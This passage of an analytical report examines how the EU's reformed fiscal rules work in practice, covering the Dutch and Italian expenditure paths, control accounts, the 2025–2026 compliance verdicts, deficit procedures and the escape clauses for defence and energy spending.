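| Yearly ceilings in the plan | 4.7, 3.5, 3.1, 3.5, 3.7% (2026–2030) | 1.3, 1.6, 1.9, 1.7, 1.5% (2025–2029) |
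| Total growth over the five years | 19.9% | 8.3% |

The conversion formula reproduces the Dutch average of 3.7%. Potential growth and inflation add up to about 3.9% before rounding, and an improvement of 0.1% of GDP a year, divided by spending of about 44% of GDP, subtracts 0.2 points. In Italy, potential growth and inflation would allow 2.8%, but the ceiling is 1.5%, mostly because Italy has to make a larger adjustment. With inflation at 2%, Italian net expenditure has to shrink by about 0.5% a year in real terms. Dutch net expenditure can grow by about 1% a year in real terms.

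The Dutch path also shows how much depends on a few assumptions. After a new government took office in February 2026, the Commission calculated that the Netherlands needed a structural primary balance of at least 0.1% of GDP by 2029. That would have let net expenditure grow by 17.7% over five years. The Dutch government changed two estimates. It used newer budget data to put the 2025 structural primary balance at −0.4% of GDP instead of −0.6%, and it raised assumed inflation for 2027 from 2.1% to 2.5%, which also raised it for the following years. These changes lifted the total to 19.9%. Dutch net expenditure is a little over €500 billion, so the difference comes to roughly €11 billion a year by 2030.

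The Dutch government's inflation estimate uses the higher of two forecasts for each year. For 2026 it kept the Commission's figure of 3.3% rather than the 2.9% expected by the CPB, the country's independent economic forecaster. For 2027 it took the CPB's figure. Each forecaster expected prices to rise by just under 5.5% over the two years, but the combination gives 5.8%. The government argued that the conflict in the Middle East would push up energy prices, and the Commission's next forecast, with inflation of 3.2% in 2026 and 2.5% in 2027, supported it.

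The resulting ceilings match, in every year, the spending growth that the CPB already expected under the government's budget. The government chose to follow the CPB's yearly profile, but the totals match as well. Officials may have chosen their assumptions to get that result. However, each change was defensible by itself, and the Commission found both "duly justified".

If the Dutch government follows the path and then changes nothing, the Commission projects a deficit of 3.0% of GDP in 2039, exactly at the limit, and debt of 51.2%. The CPB expects the deficit to reach 3.1% in 2034 and debt to reach 62% in 2039. The projections differ mainly because the CPB counts the later effects of policies the government has already announced, while the Commission assumes no policy changes after the adjustment.

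Italy's plan used different assumptions from the Commission's for nine variables, but its average ceiling stayed at the 1.5% in the reference trajectory. The 2024 deficit was smaller than the Commission had expected, at 3.8% of GDP instead of 4.4%, which made room for more spending. A more cautious assumption about how strongly tax revenue responds to growth offset this.

To get seven years instead of four, Italy promised 24 reforms and investments, including faster civil courts, stronger action against tax evasion and more childcare. Several were already in the recovery plan that Italy had agreed with the EU in exchange for pandemic funds. The law allows countries to count such commitments in the first round. Italian officials estimated that the reforms whose effects they could model would raise GDP by 0.5% by 2031. Without the extension, Italy would have had to improve the balance by about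 0.9% of GDP a year to make the same total adjustment.

Italy also passes the Article 7 safeguard partly because of when the measurement starts. Under the plan, debt rises from 135.8% of GDP in 2024 to 137.8% in 2026, but this rise does not count because the average runs only from 2027, when Italy expected to leave the excessive deficit procedure. From then until 2031, debt falls by an average of 1.2% of GDP a year, more than the required 1%. Over the whole seven years, it falls by less than half a point a year. Debt is projected to fall to 113.7% of GDP in 2041, but only if Italian governments keep the structural primary balance at the 3.2% of GDP it reaches in 2031 for another decade, apart from changes in ageing costs.

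### Estimates used once, then frozen

The Commission still relies on uncertain estimates of potential growth, future interest rates and the structural balance for the starting year, and some of these are the same quantities that discredited the old rules. But it now uses them only once, to set the path, and the Council's decision then freezes them. D'Elia, the Commission official in charge of debt analysis, calls the endorsed path "the only reference during implementation" in *The European Commission's DSA in the Economic Governance Framework* (2025), a presentation to a Finnish parliamentary working group. Officials may still revise the yield of tax measures, but not the ceiling. A limit on AI might be set in a similar way, by using a contested estimate of risk to set a fixed limit on something developers control.

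Forecasts for the Netherlands changed quickly after the government submitted its plan. In spring 2026 the European Commission expected the Dutch economy to grow by 1.0% that year, and by November it expected 1.8%. The spending ceilings for 2026 and 2027 nevertheless stayed at 4.7% and 3.5%.

Italy's net expenditure is very close to its frozen path, according to the Council of the European Union's *Recommendation on the economic, social, employment, structural and budgetary policies of Italy* (2026). Yet the Commission now expects debt of 139.2% of GDP at the end of 2027, compared with 137.5% in the plan. Debt is still rising mainly because of old tax credits for home renovation. These counted towards the deficits of earlier years, but the government is only now paying for them in cash. Italy does not have to make up for the extra debt with further cuts before its next plan. That is fair to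 the current government, which cannot undo the credits.

In 2026, national budget watchdogs in nine of 27 countries considered it implausible that debt would be on a downward path by the end of the adjustment, according to the EU IFIs Network, which represents them. Several showed that debt would still be rising even if the government kept strictly to its ceilings. The Dutch negotiation supports Germany's earlier objection about the weight of assumptions, since two changes added more than two points to the permitted growth.

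D'Elia defends the method by arguing that simpler measures would be worse. Current debt is a poor predictor of whether a country will get into trouble, because interest, growth and ageing costs differ so much between countries. She also stresses that outsiders can reproduce most of the analysis in a spreadsheet. They can then see which assumption drives a result, as in the Dutch case, but not whether that assumption is right. In her presentation, she describes the sequence of plans as a "built-in memory", since each new plan starts where the last one ended. Errors in one path therefore raise or lower the adjustment in the next.

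Politics partly determines how long the estimates stay frozen. A newly appointed government can submit a new plan. Any government can also ask to revise its plan if objective circumstances make it impossible to carry out, but it must ask at least twelve months before the plan ends. The new trajectory may not postpone the effort and should not normally reduce it. Pench warned before the first plans were in place that repeated revisions would weaken the debt requirements. The Dutch path of July 2026 replaced one that the Council had set eighteen months earlier and that the Netherlands had exceeded in 2025. The new ceilings count growth from 2025, so they build on that year's higher spending. However, the higher spending also weakens the starting balance, which increases the adjustment the formula requires.

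## What happens when a government exceeds its path, and what has happened so far?

The Commission keeps a control account for each country, a running record of how far net expenditure has been above or below its path. Overspending adds a debit and underspending adds a credit. Under Article 22 of the 2024 regulation, the account uses only outturn data, meaning recorded figures for a year that has ended. The first ceilings applied to 2025, so the Commission could not calculate a balance for any country until the 2025 figures arrived in spring 2026. The assessments it publishes each November, while parliaments are still debating their budgets, are based on forecasts and serve as warnings.

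### How the account works

The ceilings limit growth rates, but the account records percentages of GDP. To convert one into the other, the European Commission subtracts the ceiling from actual growth and multiplies the result by the previous year's spending after removals. It then divides the resulting euro amount by GDP. For the cumulative balance, it adds up the euro amounts for all years since the path's base year and divides the sum by the latest GDP.

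In November 2025, the Commission expected Portugal's net expenditure to grow by 26% between 2023 and 2026, against a maximum of 23.4%. The Portugal News (2025) gave the overshoot as 0.7% of GDP, which comes from these figures:

| Portugal | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net expenditure growth | 13.2% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Ceiling | 11.8% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| Previous year's spending after removals (€ billion) | 102.3 | 113.2 | 119.6 |
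| Overshoot (€ billion) | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Cumulative overshoot (€ billion) | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| GDP (€ billion) | 289.4 | 304.3 | 319.7 |
| Cumulative overshoot (% of GDP) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The published figures are rounded, so they do not multiply out exactly. The path had no separate ceiling for 2024, and its cumulative limit implies the 11.8% rate.

Multiplying the 2.6 points of excess growth by 2023 spending gives a rough total of €2.7 billion, or 0.8% of GDP. The Commission's method gives a little less because the overshoot from 2024 stays at its original size in euros while spending grows. Economic growth also shrinks old debits as a share of GDP, so Portugal's total falls by that measure in 2026 even though it rises by €0.1 billion.

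More than half of the Portuguese debit comes from tax cuts in 2024. Spending after removals rose by about 10.7% that year, less than the path implied, but the tax cuts cost €2.6 billion and raised net expenditure growth to 13.2%.

Credits from earlier years can offset later overspending. In November 2025, the Commission expected Estonia to end that year with a cumulative credit of 2.0% of GDP and then to exceed its 2026 ceiling by 2.9% of GDP. The credit would reduce the overshoot to a cumulative debit of 1.0%. Estonia could also deduct its increase in defence spending under the national escape clause, which turned the debit into a credit of 0.5%. For countries using the clause, the Commission compares only the cumulative balance with the threshold, so the 2026 overshoot did not count against Estonia. The Commission judged Estonia's budget compliant even though it expected the deficit to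 rise from 1.3% to 4.4% of GDP in one year.

### What an overshoot can lead to

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1467/97* (1997), which ministers amended in 2024, sets out the consequences. The Commission must prepare a formal report on a country if its debt is above 60% of GDP, its budget is not close to balance or in surplus, and its debits exceed 0.3% of GDP in one year or 0.6% cumulatively. The report is the first step towards an excessive deficit procedure for breaching the debt criterion.

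Under this design, a government with high debt passes the debt test as long as it keeps to its path, because the regulation then treats the debt as falling fast enough, even if it is rising. A government with debt below 60% of GDP can exceed its path by any amount without triggering a report. It risks a procedure only if its deficit goes above 3% of GDP, which is a separate ground for a report.

In a report, the Commission weighs what the law calls relevant factors, including the risks from the country's debt, the size of the overshoot, progress on reforms, defence investment, and how growth and inflation compare with the path's assumptions. The government can add others. Serious debt problems count heavily against a country. The state of the economy can count in its favour only when the economy is weak. If debt is above 60%, the factors can prevent a procedure over the deficit only when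 the deficit is close to 3% and the excess is temporary.

If the Council opens a procedure, it sets a corrective path, a new series of ceilings that should bring the deficit below 3% by a deadline. In a procedure over debt, the corrective path must be at least as strict as the old one and should normally offset the accumulated debit. The regulation does not require the path to offset the debit in a procedure over the deficit.

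While a government keeps to its corrective path, the procedure is "in abeyance", meaning it stays open but the Commission takes no further steps. An overshoot larger than either threshold creates a strong presumption that the government has not taken effective action. The Council can then formally declare this and, if the country uses the euro, give it notice to take measures. If a government ignores the notice, the Council can fine it up to 0.05% of GDP every six months. It has never imposed such a fine, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission sets up debt-and-deficit talks with Belgium for next Spring* (2026).

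A deficit-based procedure ends when the deficit has fallen below 3% and the Commission expects it to stay there for the current and following year. The country need not have kept to its path. In November 2025, the Commission expected Malta to be 1.5% of GDP above its path by the end of 2026, well over twice the threshold, mostly because of overspending in 2024. But large revenue windfalls that year had helped reduce the deficit, which the Commission forecast at 2.8% for 2026. A year later, Malta was no longer in the procedure.

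### A new plan restarts the count

According to the European Commission's *Reflecting the economic governance framework in national fiscal policy* (2025), the cumulative balance runs from the base year of the path currently in force. When the Council endorses a new plan with a later base year, the count starts again and no longer includes earlier overspending.

In November 2025, the European Commission expected the Netherlands to exceed its path by a cumulative 1.3% of GDP in 2025, or roughly €15 billion, and by 1.7% in 2026. A new Dutch government then submitted a new plan, which the Council endorsed in July 2026. The Commission now counts cumulative growth from 2025, so the Netherlands does not have to reverse that year's overspending to comply, but the overspending did weaken the budget balance from which the new path starts.

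There is a case for restarting the count, since a newly elected government did not choose its predecessor's budgets and an old debit is a poor guide to what the debt now requires. But restarting also gives a government that expects to leave office before the next plan less reason to avoid a debit, and it gives the successor a reason to ask for a new plan early.

The Netherlands was soon in difficulty again, even though its ceilings matched the forecasts for its own budget. By November, the Commission judged that the Dutch budget for 2027 risked exceeding the ceilings by more than the thresholds allow. Because Dutch debt is below 50% of GDP, this does not trigger a report, and the Commission can only ask the government to take the necessary measures.

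### The verdicts of 2025 and 2026

Each October, euro area governments send the Commission a draft budgetary plan for the coming year. The Commission calls a budget compliant if it expects net expenditure to stay within the ceilings, after any allowance for defence. If it expects an overshoot below both thresholds, it calls the budget "at risk of non-compliance". If it expects an overshoot above either threshold, it calls the budget "at risk of material non-compliance".

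The Commission assessed 17 draft budgets in each year. The first column below comes from the European Commission's *Commission outlines priorities to boost EU competitiveness* (2025), and the second from EUbusiness' *States urged to act on EU policy priorities and control public finances* (2026).

| Verdict | 25 November 2025 | 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | Cyprus, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Luxembourg, Portugal, Slovakia | Cyprus, Estonia, France, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal, Slovakia |
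| At risk of non-compliance | Croatia, Lithuania, Slovenia | Finland, Germany |
| At risk of material non-compliance | Malta, Netherlands | Croatia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Netherlands, Slovenia |
| No verdict | | Bulgaria |

Latvia appears only in the first group, and Bulgaria, which joined the euro in January 2026, appears only in the second. Among the 16 countries in both, the number of compliant budgets fell from 11 to eight, and the number at risk of material non-compliance rose from two to six. Six countries received a worse verdict than the year before, and none received a better one.

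Even the first set of results, with 12 passes out of 17, was weaker than it looks. The Commission expected only Finland, France, Italy and Luxembourg to stay within their 2026 ceilings without any allowance. Estonia, Germany, Greece, Latvia and Slovakia passed because of the defence exemption. Cyprus, Ireland and Portugal passed because their budgets were in surplus or close to balance. The Commission still warned that all three risked exceeding their ceilings, Cyprus and Portugal by a material amount.

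*I Paesi fautori dell'austerità ora violano le regole* (Bonini, 2026) correctly notes that in the 2026 verdicts Finland, Germany and the Netherlands, long-standing advocates of strict budgets, miss their limits, while Italy and the countries that needed bailouts keep to theirs. But in 2025 three of the bailed-out countries got their verdict because of a healthy budget balance, which is an outcome, and not because they restrained spending. The same may have been true in 2026.

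The verdicts could have worsened even if governments took the rules as seriously as before. Unexpected costs, such as the energy support that several governments considered in 2026, can raise spending in any country. The account also adds up deviations from year to year, so a country that exceeds its ceiling slightly each year eventually crosses the cumulative threshold. Croatia was already close in November 2025, with a projected balance of 0.5% of GDP after the defence allowance.

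Still, the pattern of overshoots fits the incentives. Of the six countries at risk of material non-compliance in 2026, only Slovenia had debt above 60% of GDP in the Commission's forecasts from a year earlier. For the other five, exceeding the path does not lead to a report.

### Bulgaria and Hungary

Ten countries were in the excessive deficit procedure in November 2026. The Commission left the procedure on hold for eight of them: Austria, Belgium, Finland, France, Italy, Poland, Romania and Slovakia. For Bulgaria and Hungary, it recommended that the Council formally declare that they had taken no effective action. Anadolu Ajansı's *AB'de 13 ülkenin bütçe disiplini mercek altında* described this as a step that could lead to sanctions.

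Hungary had been close to this point a year earlier. The Commission expected it to exceed its corrective path by a cumulative 1.9% of GDP by 2026, but the defence exemption reduced the excess to 0.5%, just under the threshold. The Commission also held back because it did not yet have outturn data for 2025, and it had decided to escalate on forecasts alone only in particularly serious cases.

Bulgaria's position changed faster. In November 2025, it was not in the procedure, and the Commission forecast a 2026 deficit of 2.7% of GDP. A year later, the Commission wanted to escalate, but noted that savings in the 2027 budget and others the Bulgarian authorities had announced would help correct the deficit. Bulgaria is due to receive a revised corrective path from 2027.

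Bulgaria uses the euro, so the Council could give it notice and eventually fine it. The Council cannot fine Hungary under this procedure because Hungary does not use the euro, but the EU can suspend some of Hungary's EU funding.

Romania's experience suggests that the threat of losing EU funds can influence a government's budget. Its deficit was 9.3% of GDP in 2024, the largest in the EU. In summer 2025, its government adopted several packages of budget cuts and tax rises, and the Commission then decided not to propose suspending funds. The Commission expected the deficit to fall to 6.2% by 2026. Romania also had to reassure lenders, so EU pressure was probably only part of the reason for the cuts and tax rises.

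### Germany

In November 2025, the German government planned a deficit just above 3% of GDP. The European Commission found that higher defence spending explained the whole excess and saw no case for opening a procedure against Germany. In November 2026, it concluded that Germany did not meet the deficit criterion but put off a procedure because the forecasts for 2026 were uncertain, according to il Giornale's *Vergogna Ue. La Germania sfora, ma per Berlino nessuna procedura di infrazione* (2026). The Commission reached the same decision for Lithuania. The Brussels Times' *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages* (2026) reported that the Commission considered a procedure unwarranted "at this stage" in both cases.

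When a country has permission to deviate from its path, the law lets the Commission and the Council choose not to decide whether its deficit is excessive. The delay also makes practical sense because the 2026 accounts will be available in spring.

In November 2025, the Commission expected Finland's spending to be 0.5% of GDP below its path by 2026, before any allowance for defence. But defence explained only part of Finland's deficit of 4.5% of GDP, so the Commission moved towards a procedure. By November 2026, Finland was in one even though it had kept to its spending limit, while Germany was at risk of exceeding its limit and was not in a procedure.

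The two countries' deficits and defence spending differ, so the contrast does not prove unequal treatment. It does show that the 2024 reform replaced the deficit as the yearly guide for budgets but kept it as the main basis for opening and closing the procedure. Both decisions still depend on deficit forecasts and on judgements about what caused the deficit.

### How a compliant country can have a large deficit

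In its 2025 forecasts, the Commission judged 19 of the 27 EU countries compliant for 2026 and eight at risk. Surprisingly, ten of the compliant countries had forecast deficits above 3% of GDP, compared with only one of those at risk, Hungary.

Belgium is the clearest case of a government complying with the rules while its debt is forecast to rise. The Commission expected Belgium's net expenditure to grow by 2.2% in 2026, below the ceiling of 2.5%. For 2027 it expected growth of 3.1%, above the ceiling but within the allowance for defence. But the Commission forecast that without new measures, Belgium's deficit would reach 5.7% of GDP in 2028, the joint highest in the euro area with France, and that its debt would rise to 115.8% of GDP. The Brussels Times reported that Commission officials themselves stressed that compliance did not mean healthy public finances.

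The European Commission's forecasts from November 2025 show how the Belgian deficit grew:

| Belgium (% of GDP) | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 49.7 | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| Spending without interest | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.3 |
| Interest | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Deficit | 4.4 | 5.3 | 5.5 |

**Interest.** Belgium's interest costs rise by 0.4% of GDP over the two years. Net expenditure excludes them, so the government can comply without offsetting the increase. The same happens in other countries with large deficits. Poland's interest bill was set to grow from 81 billion to 113 billion zloty between 2024 and 2026, an increase of about 40%, and none of it counts against the Polish path.

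**Revenue.** Belgian revenue falls by another 0.4% of GDP. Net expenditure counts revenue lost through tax cuts, but not revenue that lags behind the economy for other reasons, such as a change in what people earn or buy. Revenue can also rise unexpectedly, as in Malta, where it reduced the deficit even though spending exceeded the path.

A path limits how fast net expenditure grows, so a country that starts with a large deficit can comply for years while its deficit is still large. France had a deficit of 5.8% of GDP in 2024. In November 2025, the Commission expected it to fall to 4.9% by 2026, with spending broadly in line with the ceilings, while debt rose from 113% to 118% of GDP. In the same round, the Netherlands, with a forecast deficit of 2.7%, was at risk of material non-compliance because its spending was growing faster than its own path allowed. The Commission judges each country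 against its own path, so its verdicts do not rank countries by the state of their finances.

In Belgium, the exemption for defence spending covered a projected overshoot of 0.5% of GDP by 2026. The overshoot doesn't count as a breach, but it still adds to the deficit because the government has to borrow the money. The European Commission expects such exemptions to leave debts and deficits higher in 2028 than planned, and to require further adjustment in the next round of plans.

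**Forecasts without new measures.** The November 2026 verdicts cover 2026 and 2027, but Belgium's 5.7% deficit is a forecast for 2028, and the Commission assumed that governments would take no further measures. Belgium would need at least €10 billion in savings or new revenue to keep the federal government and social security on the path until 2029, so the forecast partly describes what would happen if Belgium stopped complying. But Commission experts warned that even €10 billion might not make the debt and deficit fall, so some of the gap could remain even if Belgium did everything its path requires.

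The gap also affects decisions about ending a procedure. Italy's net expenditure is within its limits, and the Commission may propose closing Italy's procedure in spring 2027 if the accounts confirm that the deficit has fallen below 3%. But the Commission's forecast that the deficit will stay below 3% in 2027 and 2028 takes account of the exemptions for defence and energy security. Italy could therefore leave the procedure partly because of these exemptions, even though its debt is still rising.

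### Is the rule working?

Defenders of the rule can point out that such gaps are intended, so that governments don't have to cut spending whenever interest rates rise or tax revenue disappoints. The next plan deals with the extra debt. The European Commission said in 2025 that it had expected debt ratios to rise in the first two years, since the plans only have to put debt on a downward path by the end of the adjustment. On this view, Belgium's deficit in 2028 is a warning about the next plan, and nobody can judge the current plans until they end.

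There is also some evidence of restraint. The European Commission found that euro area governments had slowed the growth of nationally financed current spending or raised revenue in 2025. It expected current spending to have a restraining effect in Austria, Finland, France, Italy and Slovakia, which all needed to improve their balances. Across the euro area, higher investment, mainly in defence, and spending financed by EU grants largely offset this restraint. The ceilings exclude spending financed by EU grants and make room for defence, so governments may have restrained the spending that the rule targets. But the Commission did not estimate what they would have spent without the rule.

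Critics can reply that a budget should not count as compliant with a rule meant to protect public finances while the country's debt and deficit are both rising. The debt test adds little protection for highly indebted countries, because they pass it by keeping to the path. Countries with less debt can overspend without risking a report, and a new government can restart the count. Some overshoots count as compliant under the defence exemption, and although the Council can fine countries for overspending, it has never done so.

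In November 2026 the Commission attributed the rise in EU debt mainly to primary deficits, according to EUbusiness. These are deficits before interest, and governments can reduce them through the spending and tax decisions that the paths are supposed to steer. Weak revenue explains part of them, but so do slow adjustment, exemptions and overspending. This suggests that how much net expenditure the EU allows, and how firmly it enforces the limits, has contributed more to rising debt than leaving interest out of the indicator.

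Financial markets may react before the EU does. Lithuania plans deficits above the 3% limit from 2027 to 2029, although its allowance for defence is due to end in 2028. Daily Baltic's *Kubilius warns Lithuania over planned deficit breaches* (2026) reported that Andrius Kubilius, the EU's Lithuanian defence commissioner, warned that doubts about the country's finances could make borrowing much more expensive. Lenders look at the whole deficit, including the interest and defence spending that the EU's assessment excludes.

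## How do the escape clauses for defence work?

An escape clause allows a government to exceed its net expenditure path without facing enforcement. The 2024 regulation has a general clause for severe downturns across the euro area or the EU, and a national clause for a single country in exceptional circumstances. Between July 2025 and November 2026, the Council activated the national clause for 19 of the 27 EU countries, each time to allow more defence spending.

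### The two clauses

The national clause, Article 26, starts with a request from the government concerned. The Commission analyses the request and makes a recommendation. The Council can then approve a deviation within four weeks, by a weighted majority, if three conditions hold:

- There are exceptional circumstances outside the country's control.
- They have a major impact on its public finances.
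- The deviation does not endanger fiscal sustainability over the medium term.

The Council also has to set a time limit. If the circumstances persist, it can grant any number of extensions, each for up to a year.

The general clause, Article 25, needs no request, but only a severe economic downturn can trigger it. Its first period lasts one year, and the European Fiscal Board must give an opinion on any extension. The national clause, Article 26, sets no maximum for the first period and doesn't require the Board's opinion on extensions. The EU was not in a severe downturn in 2025, so the Commission turned to the national clause, even though it considered all 27 countries to be affected by the same event.

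### The terms of March 2025

On 4 March 2025 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a rearmament plan that the Commission said could mobilise close to €800 billion. Two weeks later the Commission invited every government to request the national clause and set out the terms in *Accommodating increased defence expenditure within the Stability and Growth Pact* (2025).

From 2025 to 2028, a country may exceed its path by as much as its defence spending has risen, as a share of GDP, since a reference year. This is normally 2021, the last year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The excess may not be more than 1.5% of GDP in any year. This limit does not build up over time, so a country that is 1.5% above its path in 2026 cannot go to 3% in 2027. The rule works like this:

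excused amount = the smallest of the excess over the path, the rise in defence spending since the reference year, and 1.5% of GDP

Suppose a country's defence spending has risen from 1.3% to 2.2% of GDP, and its net expenditure is above its path by 1.2% of GDP. The Commission excuses the 0.9% rise in defence spending and enters the other 0.3% as a debit in the control account. That debit is half of the cumulative threshold of 0.6%.

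The first column below repeats this example, and the other two change the size or timing of the build-up.

| % of GDP | New build-up | Very large build-up | Early build-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence spending in 2021 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Defence spending in 2024 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Defence spending in 2026 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Rise since 2021 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Excess over the path in 2026 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
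| Excused | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Counted as a debit | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The government in the last column has not raised defence spending since the ceilings began to apply in 2025. Its whole excess comes from other spending or tax cuts, yet under the wording of the Council's decisions it gets the same allowance as the government in the first column. Poland's case is similar, because it raised defence spending from 1.6% of GDP in 2021 to 2.9% in 2024. Measured from 2021, it already had an allowance of 1.3% of GDP when the period started.

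The Commission chose 2021 so that countries that had rearmed early would not be worse off than those that had waited. This reasoning has some merit, because an early build-up weakened the budget balance from which the Commission calculated the path, and so lowered the ceilings. But the choice of 2021 also means that the allowance does not always pay for new defence spending.

The Commission also proposed measuring the 1.5% limit from a path calculated without the two numerical safeguards that Germany and its allies had obtained in 2023. That would have given more room to countries whose paths are stricter because of a safeguard. In its decisions for Portugal, Austria and Spain, the Council instead measured the excess from the ceilings it had set.

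### From 15 countries to 19

The first 15 activations came on 8 July 2025. The Council of the EU's *Council Recommendations allowing Member States to deviate from the maximum growth rates* (2025) lists Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Portugal, Slovakia and Slovenia. Germany was next, and Austria received permission on 17 February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Austria authorised to activate escape clause in Stability Pact* (2026). Spain followed in June.

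Italy sent its request on 11 September 2026. The Commission assessed it positively on 8 October (Xinhua, *European Commission backs Italy's bid for defense, energy spending flexibility*, 2026), and the Council approved it on 9 November (Bonini, *Difesa ed energia, anche il Consiglio approva la flessibilità di spesa*, 2026). The eight countries without an activated escape clause are Cyprus, France, Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Romania and Sweden.

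The table compares three of the decisions, using figures from the Council of the EU's *Allowing Portugal to deviate from the maximum growth rates of net expenditure* (2025), *Allowing Austria to deviate from the maximum growth rates of net expenditure* (2026) and *Allowing Spain to deviate from the maximum growth rates of net expenditure* (2026). The last two rows give the Commission's projections if the country gradually uses its full allowance by 2028.

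| | Portugal | Austria | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of request | 30 April 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 13 April 2026 |
| Reference year | 2021 | 2021 | 2024 |
| Defence spending in the reference year (% of GDP) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Defence spending in 2025 (% of GDP) | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Extra deficit in 2028 (% of GDP) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Extra debt in 2028 (% of GDP) | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

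All three countries had used only a small part of the 1.5% by 2025. Portugal planned to reach 1.3% of GDP in 2028, which would entitle it to an excess of 0.5%, a third of the maximum.

### The extension to energy

The clause covered only defence for its first year. In May 2026, after energy prices had risen, the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, asked the Commission for more fiscal flexibility to protect households and businesses, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to grant greater fiscal flexibility to certain EU countries*. In June the Commission offered to extend the clause to energy security for governments that request it. Energy measures can account for up to 0.3% of GDP a year and 0.6% in total over 2026–2028, within the existing limit of 1.5%.

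This was not quite what Italy had asked for. According to MLex's *EU countries gain fiscal leeway for clean-energy investments through 2028* (2026), the Commission's guidance of August 2026 covers nuclear power, electricity grids, hydrogen and renewables, but excludes fossil-fuel subsidies and measures that only cushion high prices. The Italian version of the guidance, the European Commission's *Orientamenti per gli Stati membri sull’ampliamento della clausola di salvaguardia nazionale* (2026), says the eligible measures are covered because governments may face high initial costs if they speed them up.

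Italy had to activate the clause for defence before it could use it for energy. It plans to use up to 0.3% of GDP a year for defence and the same for energy in 2027 and 2028, which would take it exactly to the cumulative energy limit. The Italian finance minister, Giancarlo Giorgetti, said the energy money would go mainly to renewable power and storage, local transport and railways, and insulation for schools, hospitals and other public buildings (Di Capua, 2026, *Ok Ue all'Italia sulla clausola di flessibilità per difesa ed energia*). He called the inclusion of energy an Italian battle that would benefit every country.

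So a clause that the Council first activated because of a military threat can now cover railway building. In June 2025 the European Fiscal Board had recommended limiting the flexibility strictly to defence. Its chair, Pieter Hasekamp, warned that the flexibility should not become "a backdoor for broader fiscal loosening".

The Commission can answer that the overall limit has not changed. A country that already uses its full 1.5% for defence gains nothing from the extension unless it spends less of the allowance on defence. Agence Europe pointed out that governments could even cut defence spending to make room for energy. But few countries are near the limit, and the extension lets the rest spend more in practice. It also gave Italy, one of the most indebted countries, a reason to join after staying out for more than a year.

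### Is a chosen increase outside a government's control?

The Commission treats Russia's war and the threat to European security as the exceptional circumstances. No EU government controls these, so the first condition is met as the law words it. The second condition is harder to apply because the effect on public finances depends on a government's decision. A flood or a recession costs money whatever the government does, but a military threat raises spending only if the government decides to rearm, and it can choose how much to spend and over how many years.

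Governments' different responses to the same war show how much choice they had. In *Europe's Defence Surge Will Squeeze Social Spending Once the Escape Clause Expires*, Heimberger (2026), an economist at the Vienna Institute for International Economic Studies (wiiw), summarises a study he co-wrote for the European Parliament. Average defence spending in the EU rose only from 1.3% of GDP in 2021 to 1.5% in 2024. It rose from 2.0% to 3.7% in Estonia, stayed broadly stable in Portugal, Slovakia and Spain, and fell in Bulgaria, Greece and Italy. A country bordering Russia has less choice than one on the Atlantic, but the Council applied the condition to both in almost the same words.

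Spain's case stretches the condition furthest. Its defence spending rose by 0.1% of GDP between 2024 and 2025, a third of the yearly overshoot that can trigger a report on a highly indebted country. The Council still concluded that the increase had "a major impact on the public finances of Spain", relying also on the Spanish government's commitment to meet its future NATO targets. If a planned increase of unstated size is enough, probably any government could meet the condition.

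The timing is also awkward, because the full-scale war was almost three years old when the Council set the paths of Portugal and Spain in January 2025. The Council set Austria's path on 8 July 2025, the same day it activated the clause for the first 15 countries, and Austria asked for an exemption five months later. In its request, Austria cited arms purchases and a geopolitical situation that had worsened during 2025. Heimberger also mentions growing uncertainty about security relationships with the United States, which would make 2025 different from earlier years of the war.

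Governments could instead have submitted new plans that included higher defence spending. The Commission would then have had to fit that spending into its debt analysis, and governments would probably have had to find savings elsewhere immediately. The Commission told them they did not need to revise their plans. This made the response faster, but it treated a foreseeable, lasting cost as an exception. Anyone designing an escape clause for a limit on AI would face the same choice between reacting quickly and recalculating the limit.

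### How the Council tests sustainability

The Council tests the third condition, that the deviation must not endanger sustainability, much more lightly than the Commission tests a medium-term plan. Its decisions for Portugal, Austria and Spain report only the effect on the deficit and debt in 2028, with no adverse scenarios or random shocks. The Council acknowledges that using the full allowance would probably require additional adjustment afterwards. It concludes that public finances remain sustainable because the increase in debt is limited and the government has committed to making that adjustment in its next plan.

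The Commission must send the European Parliament its own analysis of sustainability, which may go further. But the reasoning in the Council's decisions depends on a promise about budgets after 2028, which future governments would have to keep. The European Fiscal Board had asked for more, advising governments using the clause to present medium-term plans showing how they would finance higher defence spending through adjustments elsewhere in the budget.

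### Can the exemption cover defence alone?

Under Article 22(7), when the Council has activated either clause, a country's control account "shall not record deviations". Read literally, the rule switches off the whole account, even for overspending unrelated to defence. This makes sense in a severe recession, when governments need room to spend more across the whole budget, but it fits badly with an exemption for one kind of spending.

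The Commission and the Council read Article 22(7) more narrowly. Overspending due to higher defence spending does not count as a debit, but the Commission records it as a separate memo item. Any other deviation still enters the account. The Council included this limit in the decisions that grant the permission, which state that only the deviations they allow will not count as debits.

I think the narrow reading is easier to defend from the regulation's purpose than from its wording. If activating the clause once switched off the account for four years, a small rise in defence spending could hide any amount of other overspending. But a government with a large debit could argue that the regulation uses the word "deviations" without qualification, and that a Council recommendation cannot change the regulation.

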